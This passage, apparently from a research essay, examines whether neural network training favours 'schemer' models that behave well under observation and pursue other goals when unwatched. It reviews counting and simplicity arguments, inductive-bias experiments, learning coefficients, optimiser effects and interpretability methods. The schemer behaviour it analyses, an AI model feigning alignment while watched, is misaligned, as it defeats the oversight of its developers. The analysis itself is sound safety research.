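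- Choose the chord's two ends at random. If we turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner, the chord is longer than a side when the other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
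- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint lies inside a circle of half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

"At random" has a definite meaning here only once someone says how to choose the chord. A related puzzle makes the connection with Goodman clearer. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides under 1 centimetre. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only an eighth of them do. Length and volume describe the same cubes, just as "green" and "grue" describe the same emeralds, but "equally likely" means something different in each vocabulary.

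Goals raise the same problem. If we give each of Carlsmith's four classes of model an equal chance, the probability of a schemer is 1/4. If we instead give each goal an equal chance, and most goals belong to schemers, the probability is close to 1. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob will eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob chooses a restaurant at random, he will probably eat Chinese food. But if he chooses a type of food first, the number of restaurants matters much less. Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls a "hazy" counting argument, concluding only that scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals could lead to it and we don't know what SGD favours.

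Belrose and Pope reject that version too, because it still relies on the principle of indifference. Carlsmith replies that they offer no better way to reason when we know very little. If one of a thousand townspeople is the murderer, it seems reasonable to spread our suspicion fairly widely, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. This supports giving schemers some probability at the start, but that probability should change quickly once we learn anything about how training works.

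To claim that the goals we want are a tiny share of all goals under most ways of dividing them up, we would have to count those ways, which raises the same problem again. It would be better to ask which divisions correspond to something in the training process. The philosopher Michael Huemer has a rule of this sort, which Belrose and Pope discuss without accepting. His rule is that if one thing explains another, we should apply indifference only to the first. Under this rule, if a model's goal explains its behaviour, we may count goals but not behaviours, and the overfitting parody no longer applies to scheming.

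Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour comes first and that a goal is only our summary of it. They compare this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, a frog with either aim eats equally well, so natural selection doesn't favour either. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog is after, but Belrose and Pope think there need not be. Carlsmith disagrees about goals in general, since a person buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there.

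This disagreement affects the simplicity argument as well as the counting argument. If Belrose and Pope are right, a network may have no separate goal whose length could affect training. Asking about the length of a goal makes more sense if advanced models plan as people do when they buy tickets.

Even an agreed count of goals may matter less than it seems to. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, and that each step of SGD can halve the number of goals remaining. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to overcome the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. But however many steps there are, SGD might not remove schemers unless something, such as their extra reasoning, makes them score worse than honest models.

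### Weak constraints and short descriptions

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that good generalisation is caused by what it calls weakness, not by simplicity. A weak policy rules out as little as possible while still giving the right answers on the examples seen.

In his formal model, a fact is a set of possible states of the world in which something holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts, and a statement combines facts from it. A statement's length is the number of facts it contains, and its weakness is the number of statements in the vocabulary's language that contain all of those facts. Suppose one fact holds in states 1, 2 and 4 and another holds in states 1, 3 and 4. To say that the world is in state 1 or state 4, we have to combine both facts. If we add a third fact that holds in exactly those two states, that fact alone is enough.

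If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every situation can be described with a single fact. This is why Bennett calls complexity an illusion created by the choice of vocabulary. Bennett's written definition makes a statement equivalent only to itself, but the proof needs a looser definition, in which two statements are equivalent if they hold in the same states. With that definition, its conclusion is much the same as Scorzato's Ξ = 0.

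Bennett also explains why short descriptions still tend to work well. People design languages for particular purposes, and natural selection shapes how animals represent things. In both cases the vocabulary has to be small enough to use, so it helps to have short forms for weak, versatile constraints. Short descriptions are therefore correlated with success but don't cause it. Similarly, people who leave an accident in an ambulance die more often than those who walk away because they are more badly hurt.

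Bennett reports that choosing weak policies instead of short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500% in earlier experiments. His 2023 paper says the weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the short ones, so the 110% seems to be a ratio, meaning a gain of about 10%. The experiments compared two rules for choosing a policy and didn't test which policies SGD produces.

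Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that every task in a vocabulary is equally likely. This is the principle of indifference again, applied to tasks, and it depends on the vocabulary, which determines what tasks there are. Weakness depends on the vocabulary too, because we measure it by counting statements. Even with an agreed vocabulary, it is hard to say whether weakness would favour schemers. A schemer and an honest model each act in a definite way when the developers are watching and when they aren't, so neither policy obviously rules out less than the other.

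## Which functions do neural networks favour, and in what sense are they simple?

A network's architecture (how its parts are wired together), the random numbers it starts from and the procedure that adjusts them give each possible outcome of training some probability. That probability is the same whether we describe the outcomes in English or in a grue language, so we can find out what a network favours without choosing a vocabulary. This is the strongest answer to Goodman that a defender of the simplicity argument has. Researchers have measured some of these probabilities in small networks and checked whether the favoured outcomes are simple.

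### From parameters to functions

Each setting of a network's parameters makes it compute one function, a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings can give the same function, so if we draw the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of possible settings that compute f.

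A made-up network with two parameters, w and b, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, shows how the shares can differ. Its input x is 0 when the developers are watching and 1 when they aren't. The network helps if wx + b > 0 and otherwise goes after gold, so it helps when watched if b > 0 and when unwatched if w + b > 0.

| What the network does | Share of the settings |
|---|---|
| Always helps | 3/8 |
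| Always goes after gold | 3/8 |
| Helps only if watched | 1/8 |
| Helps only if unwatched | 1/8 |

Suppose training rules out every setting that doesn't help when watched. Among the remaining settings, always helping is three times as common as helping only when watched. Someone who thinks in terms of "helg" and "golp" would find the same ratio.

The odds still depend on how the designers encode the input, though. If they write −1 for "watched" and 1 for "unwatched", the network helps when watched if b − w > 0 and helps when unwatched if b + w > 0. Each of the four functions then takes exactly a quarter of the settings, and the 3 to 1 advantage disappears. Nothing settles which notation to use in Goodman's puzzle, but the designers of a real network have already chosen one, so the odds are definite for that design.

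### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

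Some functions came up again and again. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws. If this pattern continues among functions too rare to turn up in any sample, the probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude.

To find out whether the common functions were simple, the researchers wrote each one as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured how well it compressed. They used the Lempel-Ziv method, which reads through a string and adds an entry to a dictionary whenever it meets a new pattern. Their score is

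C(x) = log₂(length of x) × the average number of entries, reading forwards and backwards.

A repetitive string needs fewer entries than a random-looking one. All the high-probability functions had low scores. The researchers found a similar result when they measured the size of the smallest logical formula for each function, or how often changing one input changed the answer. These measures correlate but rank some functions differently, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which best captures the regularity of real data.

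The compression score also depends on notation, because someone has to choose an order for the 128 inputs. The researchers used numerical order and note that any simple ordering gives nearly the same scores. Goodman would ask what makes an ordering simple. A scrambled order would make many regular functions look random, but the scores would then presumably stop predicting which functions the network produces. That is a reason from outside language to prefer numerical order, which is the kind of reason the simplicity argument needs.

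### Does training follow the same odds?

SGD does not draw parameters at random, so it might favour quite different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* describes a test in which researchers trained a network a million times, from different random starting points, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. Each time, they recorded its answers on 100 further images, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers. They then estimated how often each set would arise if they drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that classified every training image correctly.

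The same few tens of these sets made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map, which exists before training starts, and that SGD adds smaller effects.

A factor of ten is tiny beside 30 orders of magnitude, but it equals 3.3 bits, and Hubinger allowed that the schemer's advantage might be only ten bits. An approximation that explains very well why networks can read digits may therefore be too coarse to distinguish between two models that both do everything right in training.

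*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports an experiment that deliberately varied the bias. The researchers again used networks with seven inputs, but with ten layers of neurons that apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. Larger random starting weights weaken such a network's preference for compressible functions. The researchers trained a strongly biased version and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until each made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half. The strongly biased network did much better on the test half when the function to be learned was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

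Even the weakly biased network was far from neutral, since the researchers estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. That was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵅᴷ, then

chance of getting complexity K ∝ 2ᴷ × 2⁻ᵅᴷ = 2⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾ᴷ.

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is close to the result for the strongly biased network. With α = 0.9, a complexity of 100 bits is 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as one of 20 bits.

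An α of 1 means that each extra bit halves a function's probability, the kind of bias Hubinger's argument seems to assume. The experiment gives that assumption some support, at least for small networks and compression scores. It also undermines his shortcut of comparing only the shortest model in each class. If the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, that cancels the halving, and all the 30-bit functions together are as probable as all the 20-bit ones. The longer members of a class then matter as much as the shortest. The scores also describe everything a network does, and none of these experiments measured a goal.

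### Is the theory behind the bias empty?

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, offer a general explanation. They consider any procedure that turns inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA molecules or a model of financial trading, and ask how often random inputs produce a given output x. They predict that

log₂(1/P(x)) ≥ a × C(x) + b,

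approximately, where C(x) is the measured complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the procedure but not on x. Complex outputs must therefore be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply this to networks by treating the parameters as the input and the function as the output.

The proof starts from the kind of code that Alice and Bob made from their forecasts, which gives each output x a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. Anyone who has the procedure can run it on every possible input, work out each output's probability and rebuild the code, so their shortest description of x is at most about as long as its codeword.

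Carlsmith worries that this is vacuous, since the same reasoning works for any probability distribution whatever. He is right about this step.

In the second step, Dingle and colleagues restrict the claim to procedures that are themselves simple to describe. Describing such a procedure takes only a few bits, so a probable output must have a short description even without prior knowledge of the procedure. To show that the restriction matters, they built a procedure that violates it. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 grid of random +1s and −1s, then replaces negative results with 0 and the rest with 1. The bias was strong, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs, but the favoured outputs were no more compressible than the others. The grid's 1,024 random entries determined which outputs were common. When the researchers instead built the grid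 from one simple row, shifted along by one place each time, the procedure did favour compressible outputs.

The network experiments could have turned out like the random grid. A compression program uses no information about neural networks, so it is a discovery that its scores predict which functions the networks produce. Carlsmith also finds these measurements more substantive than the theorem, although he notes that one of the researchers considers the theorem non-trivial.

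Even so, a schemer could be shorter than an honest model and still be less probable, because the theory sets an upper bound on the probability of complex outputs but no lower bound on the probability of simple ones. Many simple outputs are in fact rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the upper bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since few inputs are simple, these outputs cannot have much probability in total, but that doesn't tell us whether any particular simple output is one of them.

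Scale is also a problem, because the function that an advanced model computes reflects everything the model has learned, whether it is honest or scheming, so the ceiling is extremely low for both. In one of Dingle and colleagues' examples, a model of the body's daily clock, most randomly generated outputs lay within one or two orders of magnitude of the ceiling, or about 3 to 7 bits. I see no reason to expect a closer fit for a function with billions of bits, and a difference of a few dozen bits between two such functions could easily be smaller than the scatter.

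### Different networks favour different functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that networks have no single natural bias that we could treat as the language Goodman's problem calls for. They gave networks of many designs random parameters and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how well the outputs compressed, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce them, and how much of each function consisted of rapid oscillations.

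The largest differences came from the activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to its total input. Most modern networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, or a smooth variant of it. Random ReLU networks nearly always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. In networks that used tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Some other standard components lowered complexity, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. Adding neurons to each layer made no difference.

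The bias persisted through training. Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and asked whether the remainder after dividing the sum by M was in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could get every training example right but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the size of the signals reaching each neuron.

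In another test, the networks could predict a number either from a handwritten digit or from a band of colour beside it. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias did best on the digit. So when two rules both fit the training data, which one a network learns can depend on how its designers scaled its signals.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used an automated search to design the activation function. The researchers described the function by about 50 adjustable points on a graph, trained a network with it, moved the points to improve the network's performance on new data, and repeated the process. For classifying images, a search that started from ReLU ended at a curve very like GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network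 had to output the value of a pictured digit as a number, irregular curves did clearly better, and the resulting functions were more complex. The same was true of many of the 16 sets of tabular data, where a small change, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer.

When the search started from a flat line on the image task, it found a wavy curve that worked about as well as ReLU, though it looked unlike any standard activation function. Two networks with quite different built-in preferences can therefore do about equally well on new images. This weakens Hubinger's inference that neural networks favour a particular kind of simplicity because they succeed.

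### Does a preference for slow change rule out betrayal?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use this research against the argument for scheming. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could get away with doing so, so they think this bias makes scheming less likely.

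The two-parameter network supports them, because a faint cue does make a switch unlikely there. Suppose the input still reads 0 when the developers are watching but only 0.2 when they aren't. Then 95% of the settings that help when watched also help when unwatched, so the odds in favour of steady helpfulness rise from 3:1 to 19:1. With a strong cue of 5, the odds fall to 11:9.

But a cue that is faint in the input need not stay faint inside the network. "Delete the files" and "Don't delete the files" differ by one word, yet a useful assistant must respond to them in opposite ways. Training teaches language models to amplify small differences that matter, and whether the developers are watching may become one of them. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues on goblins and other habits, language models often showed a habit only under the system prompt with which they had learned it. Researchers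 have measured the bias in terms of change relative to a network's raw inputs, such as the brightness of pixels, but for a schemer the relevant change is relative to whatever the network has learned to represent.

How one measures change also matters. In the follow-up study, Teney and colleagues move in a straight line from one training example to another and add up all the rises and falls in the network's output along the way. A function that stays level scores 0. One that climbs from 0 to 1 scores 1, whether it climbs gradually or in a single jump, and one that goes up and down between 0 and 1 ten times scores 20. A sudden betrayal therefore scores no higher than a gradual one. A measure based on oscillations gives sharp edges a higher score, although the two measures usually agree closely. The developers are watching in every training example, so the lines between examples may never reach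 the point where a schemer would switch. A schemer would then get the same score as an honest model that behaves identically in training.

So the preference for slow change is some evidence against scheming. It would be strong evidence if the network could barely represent the difference between being watched and not being watched, but a capable schemer represents that difference well by definition. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument applies better to models that answer at once than to models that write out their reasoning first, because writing it out lets a model spread a long chain over many steps.

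### Room for error

All the measures so far score what a network does. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, scores how much room the parameters have. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. After n examples, the learner favours regions of parameter space where

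n × (average loss) + λ × ln(n)

is low. The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. It depends on how quickly the loss rises as one moves away from the best setting.

Suppose two models each have one parameter, w, and fit the data perfectly at w = 0. Near that point, the loss is w² in the first model and w⁴ in the second, where it rises much more slowly. Seeing n examples more or less rules out settings whose loss is above 1/n. With 10,000 examples, w must lie within 0.01 of zero in the first model but only within 0.1 in the second, so the second has ten times as much room. With 100 million examples, it has a hundred times as much. The learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and a parameter with no effect on the loss would add nothing to them. With a million examples, these coefficients give a complexity penalty of about 10 bits for the first model and 5 for the second, even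 though each uses exactly one parameter.

*Simple versus Short* applies this to computer programs run on a universal machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program. The parameters are the probabilities of misreading each symbol. A symbol that makes no difference to the output has no penalty, and a symbol that the program uses has a penalty of at most 1/2. If the program still gives the right answer after one misreading of a symbol, the loss rises at most as fast as the cube of the error rate, so the penalty for that symbol is at most 1/3. Two programs of the same length that fit the data equally well can therefore have different probabilities, because one tolerates errors better. A longer program can even be more probable than a shorter one. If the penalties add up, ten fragile symbols have a total penalty of up to 5, while fourteen error-tolerant ones have a total of at most 4.7.

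The same reasoning has a consequence for schemers that *Simple versus Short* does not discuss. If an error changed a schemer's goal from gold to stamps, it would still behave well in training, because it would still want power later. The parameters that select its final goal would then have almost no effect on the loss, so they would add almost no complexity in this sense, however long the goal might be. This is close to Byrnes's version of the counting argument, in which whatever bits come after "the goal is" become the goal. Many changes to an honest model's goal, by contrast, would show up in its behaviour and lower its score. However, a schemer also needs machinery to work out each time that it should play along, and an error there could raise the loss considerably. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but neither depends on whether "gold forever" is a short phrase.

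*Simple versus Short* warns that nobody yet understands how the preferences of a Bayesian learner relate to those of real training. It also speculates about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. A model that controls its surroundings can correct its mistakes as it goes, so its program could perhaps be simpler. If so, a preference for low learning coefficients might encourage models to pursue goals, but this would apply to honest models as well as schemers.

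### From small networks to today's models

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, but Teney and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-2. They gave it random parameters and generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The sequences were more repetitive than chance would produce, and changing the activation function affected the repetition in much the same way as in the small networks. This is evidence that large models start out with a similar bias, but it doesn't show how much of the bias remains after training on trillions of words.

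*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* separates the question of why big networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. Its experiments address only the first. The paper suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the training procedure adds, beyond the simplicity bias a network starts with. An honest model and a schemer both generalise, so the difference between them falls under the second question, which these experiments tell us little about.

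Reinforcement learning makes the training of today's models even less like the experiments. It usually starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, which a random draw of parameters would never produce. The relevant probabilities are therefore those of the functions that further training can reach from that network. The model's own actions also determine which situations it meets, so there is no fixed set of examples to fit, and it never has to reach a perfect score. The probabilities are just as real as in the Boolean network, but estimating them would require repeating an expensive training run many times and finding out how each resulting model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

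## Does a trained network have a vocabulary of its own?

Carlsmith's parameter simplicity measures a goal by how many of a network's parameters encode it. Two networks that behave identically can store the same concepts in different ways, and then the counts differ. Examining an existing network therefore may not avoid the choice of a language. If a network had words of its own, researchers could count those instead. They have tried several candidates for these words, the smallest being a single parameter.

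### Single parameters

A parameter means little by itself, because other parameters can compensate for it. Suppose a signal passes through one weight, then a ReLU neuron, then a second weight. The output is the same whether both weights are 1 or the first is 100 and the second is 0.01.

Rescaling is a problem for an older idea about simplicity. Some researchers explained good generalisation by flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Flat minima seemed simple because their parameters can be specified less precisely, in fewer bits. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that rescaling can make a flat minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function. For example, if two weights are multiplied together, adding 0.01 to the second raises the output by 1% when both are 1, but doubles it when they are 100 and 0.01. Later measures, such as the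 learning coefficient, avoid this problem.

Rescaling never turns a zero into another number, so it doesn't affect how many parameters a network uses. Rotation does.

### Neurons, directions and a rotation

A few neurons have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each would stand for one concept. Most researchers now look for directions instead. The activations in a layer are a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is a weighted combination of the axes, like the one that Lu and colleagues found running from fantastical characters to the helpful assistant. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions.

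Take a made-up layer with two numbers, the first for how much a situation has to do with helping and the second for how much it has to do with gold. The next layer needs the first number, so it multiplies the two by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results. Now rotate the layer, so that the numbers (h, g) become

(0.6h − 0.8g, 0.8h + 0.6g),

and rotate the next layer's weights in the same way.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
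|---|---|---|
| Activations for help 1, gold 0 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activations for help 0, gold 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Activations for help 5, gold 2 | (5, 2) | (1.4, 5.2) |
| Weights that read off help | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Help, as read in the third case | 5 | 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 5 |

The two networks behave identically, but the first axis of the rotated one stands for a mixture, "0.6 of help minus 0.8 of gold". Someone who took the rotated axes as basic would see "help" as the mixture. This is Goodman's symmetry again, and the choice of axes changes the parameter count. Reading off help takes one non-zero weight in the original network and two in the rotated one, and the counts are reversed for the mixture.

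In a layer with a thousand numbers, a random rotation would spread almost every concept over all thousand axes, making a schemer's goal and the intended goal about equally hard to read off. To reverse which goal is easier to read off, the rotation would have to put the intended goal on an axis and leave the schemer's goal spread out.

### What breaks the symmetry

With an activation function, the rotation can change what the next layer reads. Suppose the layer applies ReLU. In the original network, ReLU leaves the activations for pure gold, (0, 1), unchanged, and the next layer correctly reads help as 0. In the rotated network, ReLU replaces the −0.8 in (−0.8, 0.6) with 0, and the next layer reads help as 0.48. ReLU acts on each axis separately, so a network that uses it may treat its axes differently from other directions.

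In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers communicate through a list of numbers called the residual stream. Features have no such reason to line up with the stream's axes, which are its individual numbers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it through matrices of weights, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that large features should therefore spread out across the axes. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, each axis should get about 1/√1,280, or 3%, of a feature's size.

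Real transformers don't look like that. Tim Dettmers found that a few axes hold values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues later found extreme values on 20 to 60 of the 1,280 axes in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. When they randomly rotated the recorded activations, the values followed a bell curve, so the extremes lay along the original axes.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the special axes. Removing the axis-dependent part of the model's normalisation step made little difference. Rotating a finished model hardly affected its performance, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models did as well as ordinary ones, but their streams had no special axes. The special axes seem to be a side effect of training that the model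 doesn't need. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes of the loss into changes to the parameters.

Plain SGD changes the parameters in proportion to the slope. But according to *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026), the default for language models over the past decade has been Adam, which also divides each parameter's change by the typical size of that parameter's own slopes. Suppose the slope is (1, 0) in the original network and therefore (0.6, 0.8) in the rotated one. Ignoring step size and sign, SGD changes the rotated parameters by (0.6, 0.8), which is (1, 0) again after undoing the rotation. Adam's first step divides each nonzero number by its own size, so it changes the original parameters by (1, 0) and the rotated ones by (1, 1). Undoing the rotation turns (1, 1) into (1.4, −0.2), so the two networks are no longer equivalent.

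*adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up to the work of Elhage and colleagues, describes the same contrast for a whole network. If you rotate the network's parameters before training and undo the rotation afterwards, SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Diego Caples, who worked on the follow-up, guesses that a network trained first with Adam and then with SGD would keep its special axes, because nothing in SGD would counteract them.

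Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention layers, where two matrices affect the scores only through their product, so rotating them together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers whose starting weights differed only by such a rotation. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their matrix products were 56% apart on a standard measure of distance between matrices.

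The choice of optimiser also affected how simple the solutions were. Singh built a 40 × 40 table of numbers from only three independent patterns and gave nine optimisers too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many tables fitted. The four optimisers that are unaffected by rotations, including gradient descent, each recovered the table with an error below 0.3 at some step size. The other five, including Adam, never did, and they tended to find tables with more patterns. Having fewer patterns is one kind of simplicity, which gradient descent favoured here and Adam didn't, although both fitted the measurements. An argument about "the inductive bias of SGD" may therefore not apply to the optimisers that developers use.

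Adam's performance depends partly on the choice of axes. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss, but they rotated only the residual stream. According to *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), even a small rotation of the training data can change the boundary that Adam and similar methods learn between two classes.

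So a trained network can have special axes for a reason unrelated to anyone's choice of words. But that reason depends partly on which optimiser the developers use. Muon, a newer optimiser that has outperformed Adam in training large language models, is unaffected by the rotations that Singh studied. Special axes are also useful as a vocabulary only if the concepts that matter lie on them, and nobody has shown that helpfulness or gold does.

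### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can find directions that don't lie on an axis. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Its loss is

(error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (a penalty for using many entries),

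where λ sets how strongly the researchers prefer short combinations. They then read the texts on which each entry is active and give it a label.

This looks like the kind of word list that the simplicity argument needs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the units in such a list are canonical, meaning that the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

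The small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary with 768 entries. Adding unmatched entries to the smaller dictionary usually made its reconstructions more accurate.

The large dictionaries were not atomic, meaning that they had entries that could be split into simpler parts. To see why, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have a separate entry for every combination, which lowers the penalty because each picture then needs one entry instead of two. When Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary, it split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German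 and words starting with a capital E.

Whether "Einstein" is one word or several therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose. They also choose the penalty, which the original network was never trained to keep low. A large enough dictionary might have a single entry for "assist people honestly, safely", like the word "help" in Language B, while a smaller one would need a phrase. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. This is sensible for finding or changing a behaviour, but it can't show which of two goals is shorter for the network itself.

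Even with a fixed size, the dictionary may not be unique. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, according to the title of a 2025 paper cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Concepts picked out by what they do

Perhaps a concept belongs to the network's vocabulary if the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be running, and a place in the network for each of the algorithm's intermediate results. They run the network on one input, replace the activations at one of those places with the activations from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

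*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The paper tried only two such algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network that passed the test perfectly. Each algorithm had at least one perfect match.

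They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole job alone, then interpreting the neurons in each part. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one.

These networks are tiny. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model is much larger but also has to do many more things, so the experiments don't show whether it would have more interpretations or fewer.

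In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about the test, which uses a map to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's intermediate results. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm passes the test on any network that gives the same answers. For example, no layer can lose information about the input, and every layer must still be able to produce every possible output.

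The experiments went further than the theorem, because the map succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks the other person. A complicated map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random parameters. One of the models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start of training.

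This raises a problem for the argument about schemers, though Sutter and colleagues don't say so. A schemer's algorithm and an honest one give the same answers in training. If a network also gives those answers and meets the other conditions, a researcher using an unrestricted map could find either algorithm in the network.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, the match was close only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's progress at the task. This gives some support to the linear representation hypothesis, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. There is also good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. And a rule that favours simple maps needs a way to measure their simplicity, which was the original problem.

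Testing the map on new cases is a better check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it did badly. This suggests that the map had memorised much of what it seemed to find in the network. A vocabulary that still works on new inputs is much more likely to belong to the network, but developers may be unable to supply test inputs on which an honest model and a schemer differ.

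### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

If separately trained networks consistently learned the same concepts, those concepts would be harder to dismiss as products of a researcher's method. The networks' axes usually differ, but that may not matter. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation. After fitting one rotation to a single batch of activations, McCann could move a sparse autoencoder's dictionary from one model to another without retraining it. The models were small, and the larger had about 70 million parameters.

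In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text.

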